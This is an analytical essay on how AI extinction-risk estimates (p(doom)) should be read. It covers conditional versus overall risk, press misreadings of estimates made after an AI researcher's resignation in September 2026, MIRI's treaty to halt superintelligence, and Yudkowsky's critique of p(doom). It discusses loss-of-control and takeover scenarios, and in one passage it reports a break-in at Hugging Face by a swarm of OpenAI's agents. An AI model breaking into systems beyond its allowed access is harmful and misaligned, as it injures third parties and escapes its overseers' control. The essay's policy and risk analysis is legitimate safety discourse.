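A newspaper reports that Henrik, a respected economist, puts the risk at 2.5%, and a minister concludes that the country can do without the bill. Henrik's estimate is that low because he expects the bill to pass, and it goes back up to 30% if parliament drops regulation for good. Voting the bill down because of his estimate is like giving up measles vaccination because hardly anybody catches measles.

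A reader commenting on Hanania's essay made the same objection, suggesting that forecasters who aren't too worried about an AI disaster may be predicting that governments will pass regulation that prevents it.

Even someone as confident as Henrik has reason to support the bill. The 5% of futures in which regulation never arrives account for 1.5 of his 2.45 percentage points of risk. Raising the chance of regulation from 95% to 99% would cut his overall estimate to about 1.3%.

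But low estimates aren't worthless as evidence against regulation. They are strong evidence of a low default estimate when they come from people who don't expect regulation. The futures without the policy can't contribute more than the whole of the overall risk, so:

> default risk ≤ overall risk / (1 − chance of the policy)

The table applies this limit to the survey medians, treating each as one person's overall estimate.

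| Overall estimate | Highest default if the policy has a 10% chance | Highest default if it has a 50% chance | Highest default if it has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.42% | 0.76% | 7.6% |
| 3% (AI experts in the tournament) | 3.3% | 6% | 60% |
| 10% (AI researchers) | 11.1% | 20% | No limit |
| 25% (summit attendees) | 27.8% | 50% | No limit |

An AI researcher who says 10% could easily have a default estimate of 20%. But a superforecaster who says 0.38% could agree with Henrik that the risk is 30% without regulation only if they were almost 99% sure that regulation was coming. I doubt that many forecasters are that sure of anything governments will do, so figures that low probably have some other explanation.

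### Would developers be careful anyway?

Critics of regulation can argue that low estimates may reflect voluntary caution and ordinary engineering, not law. If so, that caution would happen without new policy and belongs in the default estimate, and Henrik's example doesn't apply.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes LeCun's estimate as "effectively zero". LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that people who realise a system isn't safe just won't build it. He compared human-level AI to the turbojet. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make one safe, but engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. His estimate seems to count on builders being cautious, but not on regulation of AI research, which he has argued against.

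Field's survey of 111 AI experts gives the reply some further support. The less worried respondents tended to see AI as a controllable tool. They were more likely to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Those are beliefs about technology, but none of the nine statements Field asked about concerned regulation, so the survey couldn't have detected people who were counting on regulation.

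I think the reply explains many low estimates, and someone who holds this view can consistently cite a low estimate against a new law. They then have to defend the view itself, which is harder than quoting the estimate. The turbojet is an awkward example for them, because aviation authorities have to certify an engine design before airlines can carry passengers with it. People who expect AI to become safe "like aircraft" may be counting on regulators without realizing it.

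Competition may also undermine voluntary caution. Ord worried in 2024 that the race between the big technology companies would push AI developers into riskier releases and make it harder for them to stop if their systems became too dangerous. But Insider.gr reports that in September 2026 Amodei publicly called for slower development, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was open to slowing down. Both statements show some willingness to be careful, though we can't tell from them what a company would do if its rivals refused to slow down.

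Suppose the risk is 30% if developers race and 1% if they take care, and there is an 80% chance that they will take care without any new law. The default estimate is then (0.8 × 0.01) + (0.2 × 0.30) = 0.068, or 6.8%. A law that made sure they took care would lower it to 1%, removing most of the remaining risk. If developers were 99% certain to take care by themselves, the default would be about 1.3%. The law would then reduce the risk by only about 0.3 percentage points, and its drawbacks could reasonably outweigh that benefit.

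## How did the press and public read the estimates of September 2026?

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is a good test of how people read a figure stated without any assumption about policy. It reached a huge audience within days, and he gave it in a post short enough to compare easily with the headlines. Most reports got the number right, but they were less accurate about the date and about whose estimate it was.

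### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

On the evening of September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In the posts, as transcribed in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accuses Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". AI's developers, he writes, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gives no probability and is describing what other people believe, but he clearly shares the worry, adding that no other human activity is as dangerous. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of the first post by September 13.

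Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within minutes that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet" have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" get one. In a further post, he said he thought the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

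The newsletter Interconnects praises Hubinger for being clear about which event he meant, because people who warn of "existential risk" often mean very different things. His colleague Samuel Marks described the event more broadly, as "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

Hubinger was less clear about policy. His sentence contains no "if", so read literally it is an overall estimate. But the next sentence describes the current situation at Anthropic, so he may have been assuming that the companies would carry on as they are. In a further post he clarified which systems worried him, but not what he expected governments to do about them, and he doesn't seem to have done so since.

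### Mistakes about the date and the speaker

Coxon's deadline and Hubinger's are about six years apart. "The end of the decade" means roughly 2030, while "the next decade" runs to September 2036.

The headline of Forlini's Fortune article uses "by 2030", which is a fair paraphrase of Coxon. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, gives the same reading and labels it an interpretation.

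Some accounts wrongly attached Coxon's deadline to Hubinger's figure. The L.A. Times put the chance of extinction "this decade" at more than 10% in the summary above its article, although the article itself has "within the next decade". Paddo made the same mistake in a summary. A columnist in The Irish Times asked why anyone would invest in a pension when there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everybody before the next World Cup, in 2030. He attributed the forecast to the "whistleblower". The column is partly a joke, but Coxon made no such forecast, and Hubinger, who gave the figure, still works at Anthropic.

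The change of date makes a big difference to the risk. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years comes to only about 4% by the 2030 World Cup. If the risk were 10% by the World Cup and continued at that rate, it would reach about 25% over the decade. Hubinger probably doesn't spread the risk evenly, since he expects it to come from systems that don't exist yet, but his writing gives no figure for 2030.

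L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, also credited the estimate to Coxon. It said he was convinced of a 10% probability within ten years and was referring to p(doom). But Coxon had told a reporter the day after he resigned that "the word doom is kind of silly", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Other outlets reported a later deadline than Coxon's, which was the end of the decade. Novara Media's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*, presents "within a decade" as a quotation. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber also has him saying "within 10 years" in *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, though it correctly attributes the 10% estimate.

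### What happened to "could" and "not yet"

Few reports turned the claim that AI could cause human extinction into a claim that it will. The closest was *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade*, an editorial in the South African newspaper The Citizen. Its headline says "could", but the text says that researchers like Coxon believe a massive tragedy is "only a matter of time". TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) also uses "could", but promises to tell readers how much time they have left, as if Coxon had announced a date.

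Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, objects to this and asks reporters to keep the "could". He calls Coxon's wording "conditional", but it is tentative rather than conditional in the sense that matters here, because "could" doesn't specify what the danger depends on.

More often, reporters softened Hubinger's claim, probably without noticing. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) misquotes him in its headline and puts "could" inside the probability. Taken strictly, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a 10% chance that it becomes able to, which is much less alarming than a 10% chance that it does. Forlini and the L.A. Times summary use the same wording. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, correctly reports the claim as a chance that AI "kills" all humans, but complains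 that Hubinger's job title will lead the public to mistake a guess for an expert estimate.

The Slovenian magazine Monitor left out the words "more than" in the title of *Anthropicov raziskovalec vidi 10-odstotno možnost, da nas bo umetna inteligenca pogubila* ("Anthropic researcher sees a 10% chance that AI will destroy us", 2026). Hubinger gave 10% as a minimum, so his own figure could be 11% or 60%, but the title presents 10% as his estimate. The article does open with his view that present models are low-risk, which most headlines left out.

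The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes the remark about the missing plan correctly, but then restates it more harshly, as Anthropic having no plan and being "not on a path to finding one". The original wording, "not clearly on track", is weaker. Fortune (2026) kept both the "yet" and the "clearly". Those words matter to the estimate because a company without a plan today might find one within ten years, and an overall estimate has to allow for that.

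The Citizen also added a condition. In its summary, Coxon warns that AI could exterminate humanity by 2030 "if AI development is not slowed", but his sentence doesn't contain that "if". The condition is the newspaper's inference, though a reasonable one from the whole thread, since he goes on to discuss slowing down. It turns a loose warning into something like an estimate of the risk without a slowdown.

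Plenty of coverage was accurate. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* gives the correct speaker, period and figure, and the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) quotes both men correctly. But accurate quotation didn't guarantee a sensible reading. The computer scientist Cal Newport reproduced Hubinger's post in full under a title accusing Anthropic of having threatened to kill billions of people. Estimating a risk is different from making a threat, but the estimate understandably sounded like a threat because it came from a company that was building the technology.

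### "Why are they still building it?"

Members of the public who accused others of not acting on their beliefs that month were mostly accusing the people building AI, not the campaigners. They asked why the builders didn't stop if they really thought AI could kill everyone.

Coxon's explanation in his thread was that many people at OpenAI haven't taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have, but think nobody else will act responsibly and so they must get there first. Marks gave commercial incentives and fear of less careful rivals as the reasons, and wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Fortune reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes companies going full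 speed ahead while they "practically beg for regulation or a global pause".

A company can consistently warn of a high extinction risk, keep building AI, and ask for a law to slow everyone down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it puts the risk at 20% if everyone races, 21% if it alone drops out and leaves the race to worse developers, and 5% if everyone slows down. Anyone who believed those numbers would keep building and ask for a law. The weak point is the 21%, because it is very convenient for a company to believe that dropping out would raise the risk. Coxon called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble".

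People who share an estimate can also favor different policies. A day after publishing an essay on pacing AI development, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Both men wanted development to be slower than an all-out race, but Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. Paddo overstates this difference in concluding that Amodei accepted the diagnosis and "prescribed the opposite".

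### Did Coxon say what to do?

Forlini wrote that Coxon suggested no legislation and named no projects to shut down or leaders who should resign. She took the last post to be his main call to action. It urges researchers at the labs to think about what they are helping to build and to "call for different conditions".

In the post before that one, Coxon did propose something, and wrote that he was optimistic about coordination. He thought "warning shots" had made pacing agreements between American labs more achievable. One example was that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He didn't think the world was on track to prevent a global race, and wrote that preventing it "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* fairly summarizes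 this as a call for a coordinated slowdown and a possible temporary ban.

The complaint is wrong if it means that Coxon had no policy in mind, but he did leave out nearly everything a legislator would need, such as who would impose the ban, how long it would last, and how anyone would check that a model wasn't improving. A friend of Forlini's, an arts reporter, had asked her what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse", and she could not have learned from the thread which bill to support.

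Coxon's vagueness doesn't make him inconsistent. He thought AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade and that coordination might prevent it, but he gave no probability for either, so there are no figures that could add up to more than 1.

### The plane comparison

Axios tried to explain why the figures sounded so different outside the labs. It asked readers to imagine that, just before their flight left, Boeing's safety chief put the chance of disaster with "the next generation of aircraft" at one in ten and admitted that the company hadn't worked out how to prevent it.

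When an engineer says a plane has a 10% risk of crashing, he means the risk if it flies, so nobody would reply that believing the figure makes it pointless to ground the plane. The risk is a reason for a passenger to refuse to board and for an engineer to keep the plane on the ground. Grounding the plane reduces the risk of a crash to zero, but it doesn't make the engineer's estimate wrong.

Readers can easily miss that the dangerous plane in the comparison is the one still being built, not the one they are sitting in. That fits Hubinger's further post, in which present models are low-risk and the worry is about future ones. So refusing to board wouldn't help. The useful decision is whether to finish the new plane and let it fly, which is up to Boeing and aircraft regulators.

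The comparison with grounding an aircraft makes halting AI look easier than it would be. Aviation authorities already have the power to keep an unsafe plane out of the air, but if a single AI company withdraws its own model, its rivals can keep running theirs. If the outcome is extinction, it would also kill everyone, including people who never chose to take the risk.

The plane analogy also adds an assumption that Hubinger did not state. We take the safety chief's 10% as the risk if the plane flies, but Hubinger may have meant the risk after allowing for every possible response. If the safety chief's 10% already included an even chance that the authorities would ground the plane, the risk if it did fly would be 20%. Passengers who took 10% as the risk of flying would then underestimate the danger. The Irish Times columnist, who ends by telling readers to enjoy their almost 90% chance of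 survival, may be making the same mistake.

Axios concluded that people outside the labs increasingly heard the warnings "as a safety alarm, rather than a probabilistic thought experiment". That is a better reading than the fatalistic one, because an alarm is meant to make people act.

### Christiano's condition

Paul Christiano did state a condition that week. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, had just appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee, with a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's own board. In his statement about the appointment, he predicted that humanity will permanently lose control of superintelligence, but only if somebody builds it before alignment improves. He added that "most people could die" if control is lost.

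Christiano thought reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries, though developers could do a lot by themselves, including slowing down.

He also put the "all-things-considered" risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He offered these figures as a rough statement of his beliefs, not the output of a model.

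His 15% can be consistent with expecting to lose control, because the 15% is an overall estimate and the expectation is conditional on someone building superintelligence without better alignment. If "expect" means a probability of at least 50%, and the loss of control would follow quickly, he can put the chance that anyone does this in the next three years at no more than 30%, because 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If he is 90% sure that control would be lost, the limit is about 17%. A headline writer could accurately have reported either "15%" or "more than 50%", as long as the second figure came with its condition.

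By November he was using a different condition. Zvi (2026) paraphrases him in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* as giving a 50% chance that things end disastrously "if we press ahead as fast as we can". He wanted developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment were ready. He didn't think slowing down alone would be safe, because the labs' security was weak and somebody might steal a powerful system while its makers held it back.

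The difference between September's 15% and November's 50% doesn't measure the effect of a pause. The November figure has no stated period and a vaguer outcome, and Christiano may have become more worried in between. "As fast as we can" may also be faster than developers would go under unchanged policy, in which case the 50% applies to a scenario a bit worse than the default.

### What politicians and voters took from it

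Politicians reacted more to the warnings than to Hubinger's 10% estimate. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's thread "scary as hell", according to paddo. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* quoted a British Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". Neither remark mentions the estimate.

The most ambitious proposal predated the figure. Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of the AI companies in August, urging them to pause. He followed this with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, according to the L.A. Times, would ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The bill also calls on the United States to seek international agreements against building it anywhere. California's governor signed new AI transparency bills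 in the week of Coxon's post, but the post can't have prompted the bills because the legislature had already passed them.

The warnings did make more lawmakers want to meet. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get their attention, told Intelligencer that he had arranged to see one representative in Washington and about six came. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes two of their questions, "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" The lawmakers apparently saw no difficulty in asking both when the catastrophe would come and how they might prevent it.

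Two weeks after Hubinger's post, the economist Tim Harford wondered in the Financial Times whether trading p(doom) figures was a good way to start a serious conversation about regulating AI or to avoid one. Exchanging these figures seems to have helped start one in Soares's meeting, though the Hugging Face break-in probably contributed too.

Voters also combined fear with support for action. In polling by David Shor that Zvi reproduces, 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival", and large majorities in both parties backed immediate government action, even after a reminder about the risk from China. The 64% is the share of voters who find a *threat* likely, not a p(doom), and somebody who puts extinction at 2% could easily be among them. Voters ranked AI only 22nd in importance out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

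## Do Yudkowsky and Soares contradict themselves?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares fit the critics' description better than anyone. Their 2025 bestseller is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's estimate is near the top of the published p(doom) lists, and both men campaign for a treaty they think could save everyone. If their position is consistent, the charge of contradiction is unlikely to hold against milder pessimists.

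### What the book claims

The book's title leaves out part of the condition. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the book's companion site, gives the full thesis that everyone on Earth will die if any company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". The site adds that this isn't hyperbole.

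Human survival under a ban would not be evidence against that claim, just as grounding a dangerous plane doesn't show that the engineer's warning was wrong. To refute the claim, somebody would have to build a superintelligence with roughly today's methods, and people would have to survive. This makes the thesis hard to test, because a result that confirmed it would leave nobody alive to record it.

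The condition fails if nobody builds a superintelligence, or if people first learn enough to build one safely. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore not claiming that superintelligence must be lethal. They also helped write *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work. It calls human extinction the "expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. That is a little weaker than "everyone dies", because an expected outcome can fail to happen. One of the document's five key points is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

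### What the treaty would stop

Four MIRI researchers worked out such a response in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The word "premature" matters because the restrictions are supposed to end once superintelligence is safe enough to build.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement has fifteen articles, and its main purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction "stably and verifiably". Article I forbids signatories to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. They don't have to enforce the ban on countries that stay out, but they must help with, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" to enforce it.

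Inspectors can't easily recognize a superintelligence under development, so the agreement restricts the computing power and research that would produce one. Training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would require approval and monitoring, and exceeding 10²⁴ would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that upper limit, so training another model on its scale would be banned. People could still use existing models.

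All of this depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips by tracing supply chains, checking electricity use and listening to whistleblowers.

The ban on research is the most controversial part, and the MIRI researchers admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They include it because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and inspectors would not be monitoring it. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research,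 so checking on them should be feasible.

The United States and China would lead the coalition. The MIRI researchers estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, countries could take stronger measures to disrupt a project.

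The restrictions could last for decades. Conditions for lifting them might include years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to build the technology carefully. The treaty would keep anyone from building superintelligence for now, while giving researchers time to improve on the "present understanding" that Yudkowsky and Soares consider so dangerous.

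The book's site has its own draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which it offers as an illustration by people who aren't policymakers. Its preamble also limits the aim to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", and expresses confidence that the measures "will reduce the chance of human extinction", without promising to eliminate it. The MIRI researchers also acknowledge that a secret state project, or a country outside their agreement, could defeat it.

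### "Would" or "will"?

The book's subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. Steven Levy (2025) objected in WIRED that "would" should read "will", because Yudkowsky and Soares had both told him they expect to die this way.

The objection is stronger than it may look, because the usual defense doesn't fully answer it. That defense points to the "if" in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and says the book describes what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, not what will happen. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to kill them, so they must think somebody will probably build one in their lifetimes. They therefore hold a high overall estimate of extinction risk as well as the conditional one.

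Soares gave a similar impression in WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. When asked whether everything around us would be gone in a few years, he said he didn't know when, but it could be a couple of years or a dozen. The reporter described the book as a "last-ditch" attempt by people who had given up on alignment.

We can't tell from what they told Levy how high their overall estimates are. People who "expect" something usually think it more likely than not, which could mean 60% or 99%. The difference matters because, by the limit worked out earlier, the higher their estimates are, the lower the probability they can consistently assign to a treaty that works.

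Levy is right about what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but his wording would have made a worse subtitle. "Will" would make it a forecast about what governments will do, as well as how machines will behave. The book could be right about how a superintelligence would behave without showing that governments will let anyone build one.

### Trying when you expect to fail

A better answer to Levy is that a small chance of success can be a good enough reason to try. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that she has a 5% chance of surviving with an operation and none without it. She can expect to die, tell her family so, and still consent to the operation without contradicting herself.

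A patient considering an operation needs to know its downsides and whether there is a better option. If a drug offered a better chance, say 10%, she should take the drug. If a treaty reduced the risk of extinction even slightly, the benefit would be very large. But stakes that high can seem to justify almost any scheme, however hopeless or harmful, so a pessimist needs to be careful about which long shots to support.

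Yudkowsky had tried to supply it three years before the book, on April 1, 2022, when he announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke, but his pessimism was real. According to a reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he thinks humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible plan. He thinks the right response is to maximize the "log odds" of survival, and that the way to do that is to think of it as dying with dignity.

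Yudkowsky measured "dignity" by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, which are the chance that it survives divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each doubling of the odds earns one point, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% earns about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. This gives people something to achieve even when humanity probably won't survive. But points are a poor guide to how many lives an effort would save, and Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought the odds were near even, where effort makes more difference.

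The post is written as a series of questions and answers. An imaginary reader asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. Yudkowsky replies, "Don't be ridiculous," because giving up wouldn't improve the odds.

Another imaginary reader has a clever scheme for saving the world and asks whether he should act as if it will work, since everybody will die anyway if it doesn't. Yudkowsky says no, because people who allow themselves one convenient assumption tend to make another each time they meet an unpleasant fact. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has only a one in a thousand chance of being the real one. Such schemes also use up resources, and they are often harmful because their inventors have dismissed every objection with "we're all doomed otherwise".

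Yudkowsky also thinks that lying to the public to keep it calm or to raise money, or breaking ethical rules in an emergency, wouldn't save the world. If humanity does survive, he expects it to be because some people stayed realistic until an unexpected hope appeared and were then able to use it.

This advice is compatible with campaigning for a treaty. A campaigner can tell supporters that the treaty will probably fail and is still the best thing to work on, but the advice rules out overstating its chances just because the alternative is too awful to think about.

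Yudkowsky wrote that the problem wasn't mainly one of getting people to listen. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Yet in 2025 he published a book urging people to listen. These positions are more consistent than they seem, because his example was about a few companies stopping voluntarily, and the treaty is meant to bind all of them. Still, the institute's priorities did shift. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on, as one would expect from people who had become very pessimistic about their research but saw slightly better odds elsewhere.

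*Don't die with dignity* accepts the 2022 post's goal for the sake of argument but calls its framing "demotivating and depressing". The alternative it proposes comes from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. Good players choose the move that wins if one of those cards turns up, but they remember how unlikely that is. The approach therefore needn't conflict with Yudkowsky's warning about convenient assumptions.

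### Is a treaty politically impossible?

Pursuing a treaty can be justified even if its chance of working is small, as long as it has some chance. Critics can argue that it has none because the United States and China will never sign it, or would cheat if they did.

The MIRI researchers concede a good deal of this. They wrote that neither country was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and that the political will "does not exist today". They reply that it would exist if leaders understood the danger, and that a detailed draft should be ready when they do. They also propose reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and trust-building measures, which governments might accept much sooner. Drafting the agreement in advance is the sort of thing Yudkowsky's post recommended, since it prepares people to use an unexpected opportunity.

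The organizers of the march in Washington for a treaty are hedging too. They will hold it only if 100,000 people pledge to come, because a small march "can send the wrong message". If they don't get the pledges, they plan to try something else.

The march's page cites as precedents humanity's retreat from very large nuclear warheads and some of the most dangerous biological weapons. An essay in Persuasion argues that governments could monitor and enforce a ban on superintelligence because advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on a large and traceable industrial process. These comparisons show that rival powers can sometimes agree to leave a dangerous technology alone. But the countries that gave up giant warheads kept thousands of smaller ones, and giant warheads, unlike superintelligence, were never expected to cure diseases or make their owners rich.

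A ban on superintelligence has gained some political support. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, reports that signatories of an October 2025 letter calling for a ban ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on September 8, 2026, that would ban superintelligence domestically and require the government to seek an international ban. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

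Miotti runs a group that campaigns for a ban, so he naturally picks out the encouraging signs. Introducing a bill is also much easier than passing one, and none of these moves involves China. They show that calling a treaty "impossible" is too strong, but a treaty is still far from likely.

Some people who share the worry think a ban is the wrong goal. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040, so that the world is ready. MIRI's plan is similar in that its agreement is also meant to end, but only when particular conditions are met, however long that takes, rather than by a target date.

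Campaigners disagree about whether a delay would help. Miotti writes that simply slowing down "would do nothing" about the risk of extinction. The MIRI researchers think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. If they are right, a campaign that falls short of the full treaty could still achieve something, so the case for trying is stronger than it would be if only the full treaty could help.

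Delay could reduce the chance of an *effective* treaty, though, even while politicians become more sympathetic. The MIRI researchers believed in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they warned that later advances could weaken it and that monitoring gets harder as more chips spread around the world. Yudkowsky and Soares haven't taken this as a reason to stop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

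The case for the treaty also doesn't depend on sharing their pessimism. The MIRI proposal bases its argument on the claim that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. A reader who finds Yudkowsky far too pessimistic could support the treaty on that basis, provided she thought it would work and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

### The question Yudkowsky would rather ask

Yudkowsky wishes people would stop using p(doom). A LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, reproduces his reasons from a thread on X. He had spent two decades telling people to stop swapping "timelines", their guesses about when advanced AI would arrive. Just as they seemed to be listening, they started swapping p(doom) estimates instead.

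His first complaint is that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the risk given what people do. He also objects that people with the same number may have very different ideas about how AI works, and that most of them have no training in giving accurate probabilities. He says a p(doom) works socially like a "weird astrological sign". He avoids putting numbers on his own intuitions because he thinks doing so may distort them.

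A LessWrong user called Orthonormal told Yudkowsky that he had brought this on himself with "Death with Dignity". Yudkowsky answered that the post was about *changes* in the log odds and did not try to give an absolute number. That is fair, although the post jokes about a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". His answer is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the "above 99%" in the magazine lists. One commenter found his reluctance to give a figure strange, given his firm opinions about AI takeover, and thought it would be crazy never to give one.

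Yudkowsky suggested asking instead, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" People with the same p(doom) can give different answers. Marta's two colleagues both gave an overall estimate of 50%, but one would answer "the treaty" and the other would have to name something else. Someone who thinks advanced AI will be harmless can answer "nothing".

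One commenter's answer depended on how hard human-level AI is to build. If it takes models far larger than today's, the commenter would want the United States and China to enforce a permanent worldwide halt. If a training run costing less than $50 million is enough, perhaps no policy could prevent it. You learn much more from this answer than you would from "45%", including what evidence might change the commenter's mind.

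Others on LessWrong thought the question had problems of its own. The user 1a3orn asked whether Yudkowsky meant a United Nations treaty, a rule from American regulators, or a plan that the top people at every AI company somehow come to accept. A reply narrowed it to a policy that a particular government could carry out or that many could agree to in a treaty.

1a3orn also asked why there should be a single policy, when several might be enough together but not separately. The reply was that a package of policies is itself a policy. That settles the wording, but doesn't address 1a3orn's worry that the question draws attention to dramatic measures. The word "necessary" is also a problem, because if either of two treaties would work, neither is necessary. Another commenter therefore proposed asking for "a minimal sufficient policy".

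The hardest objection to answer was about the risk that remains. No policy guarantees survival, so it is unclear whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. One commenter thought this was needlessly intellectual, because when someone asks how to fix a door, you tell them to replace the hinge without giving the probability that the new hinge will work. Another replied that predicting the future is vastly harder than fixing doors, and gave the example of asking somebody in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next fifty years.

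One participant would count extinction as prevented if the risk from AI were no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. Another remembered Yudkowsky saying that he would take any solution with a 50% risk or less, but couldn't find the source. A treaty that left a 40% risk would meet the second standard but fall far short of the first. So people who answer Yudkowsky's question still need to give a probability of extinction under their policy.

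The LessWrong post suggests at least separating the all-things-considered risk from the risk if we build superintelligence "soon under present conditions using present techniques". A commenter objected that developers will use different techniques by the time they build it, so the conditional figure could drastically overstate the danger. The commenter also expected people to keep mistaking that figure for a forecast of where the world is heading.

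That objection also applies to the book, whose thesis has almost the same condition. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that "anything remotely like current techniques" is broad enough to include the methods that companies will develop from today's. But the more broadly they read the phrase, the more they have to show, because they are then predicting the behavior of systems that nobody has designed yet. A narrow reading is easier to defend, but companies could move beyond the techniques it covers within a few years without any treaty, and the thesis would then leave open whether what they build is lethal.

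## Does it make sense to give odds on something we can still decide?

Yudkowsky complained that people need to know the risk given what they do. Some critics go further and reject the overall estimate. A forecaster can sensibly put the chance of rain at 70% because nobody chooses whether it rains, but an overall estimate of extinction risk averages over people's choices about whether to build superintelligence as if those were also outside anyone's control.

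### A "conceptual hazard"

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen takes the risk very seriously but declines to give a p(doom). He calls the concept "badly misleading" because the outcome depends on choices we can make. He thinks some choices would make doom extremely unlikely and others would make it almost inevitable within decades. Nuclear weapons or engineered viruses could probably bring it about even without superintelligence. He would rather work out which choices lead to which outcome.

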